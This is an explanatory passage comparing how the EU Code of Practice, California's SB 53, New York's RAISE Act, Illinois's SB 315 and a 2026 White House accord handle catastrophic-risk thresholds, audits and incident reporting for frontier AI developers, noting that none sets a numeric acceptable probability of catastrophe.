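None of the main rules for frontier AI states an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

| Rule | What it asks of developers | Numbers it contains |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Define measurable levels of risk; go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | None for acceptable risk |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework with thresholds, and summaries of risk assessments | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
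| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | 72 hours to report |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Pay for independent audits | One audit a year, from 2028 |
| White House accord | Form safety teams and hire outside auditors | Deadlines only |

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring a decision based on risk. Developers who sign it must explain how they decide what risk is acceptable, normally using levels based on what a model can do, and must allow a safety margin. They may express their risk estimates in numbers or words. The Code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define this.

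California's law, in force since January 2026, sets a numerical threshold for how severe a catastrophe must be but not for how likely. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to that much harm in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Anthropic's February report sets a higher bar, using "catastrophic" for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company deals with the legal definition in separate documents. A "very low" rating in that report therefore doesn't measure how likely a model is to help somebody kill 60 people. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the Californian and European definitions in one document.

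SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that "very low" was false, because the developer could say it meant 3%. A stated range would make the ban easier to enforce, so a cautious company's lawyers have a reason to prefer "very low".

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that would have forbidden the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a limit on risk set in words rather than as a number. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from The Paypers, reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

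Illinois's law takes effect on the same day. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests and used the safeguards it promised, but would need a risk limit from another source to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

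The White House accord, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.
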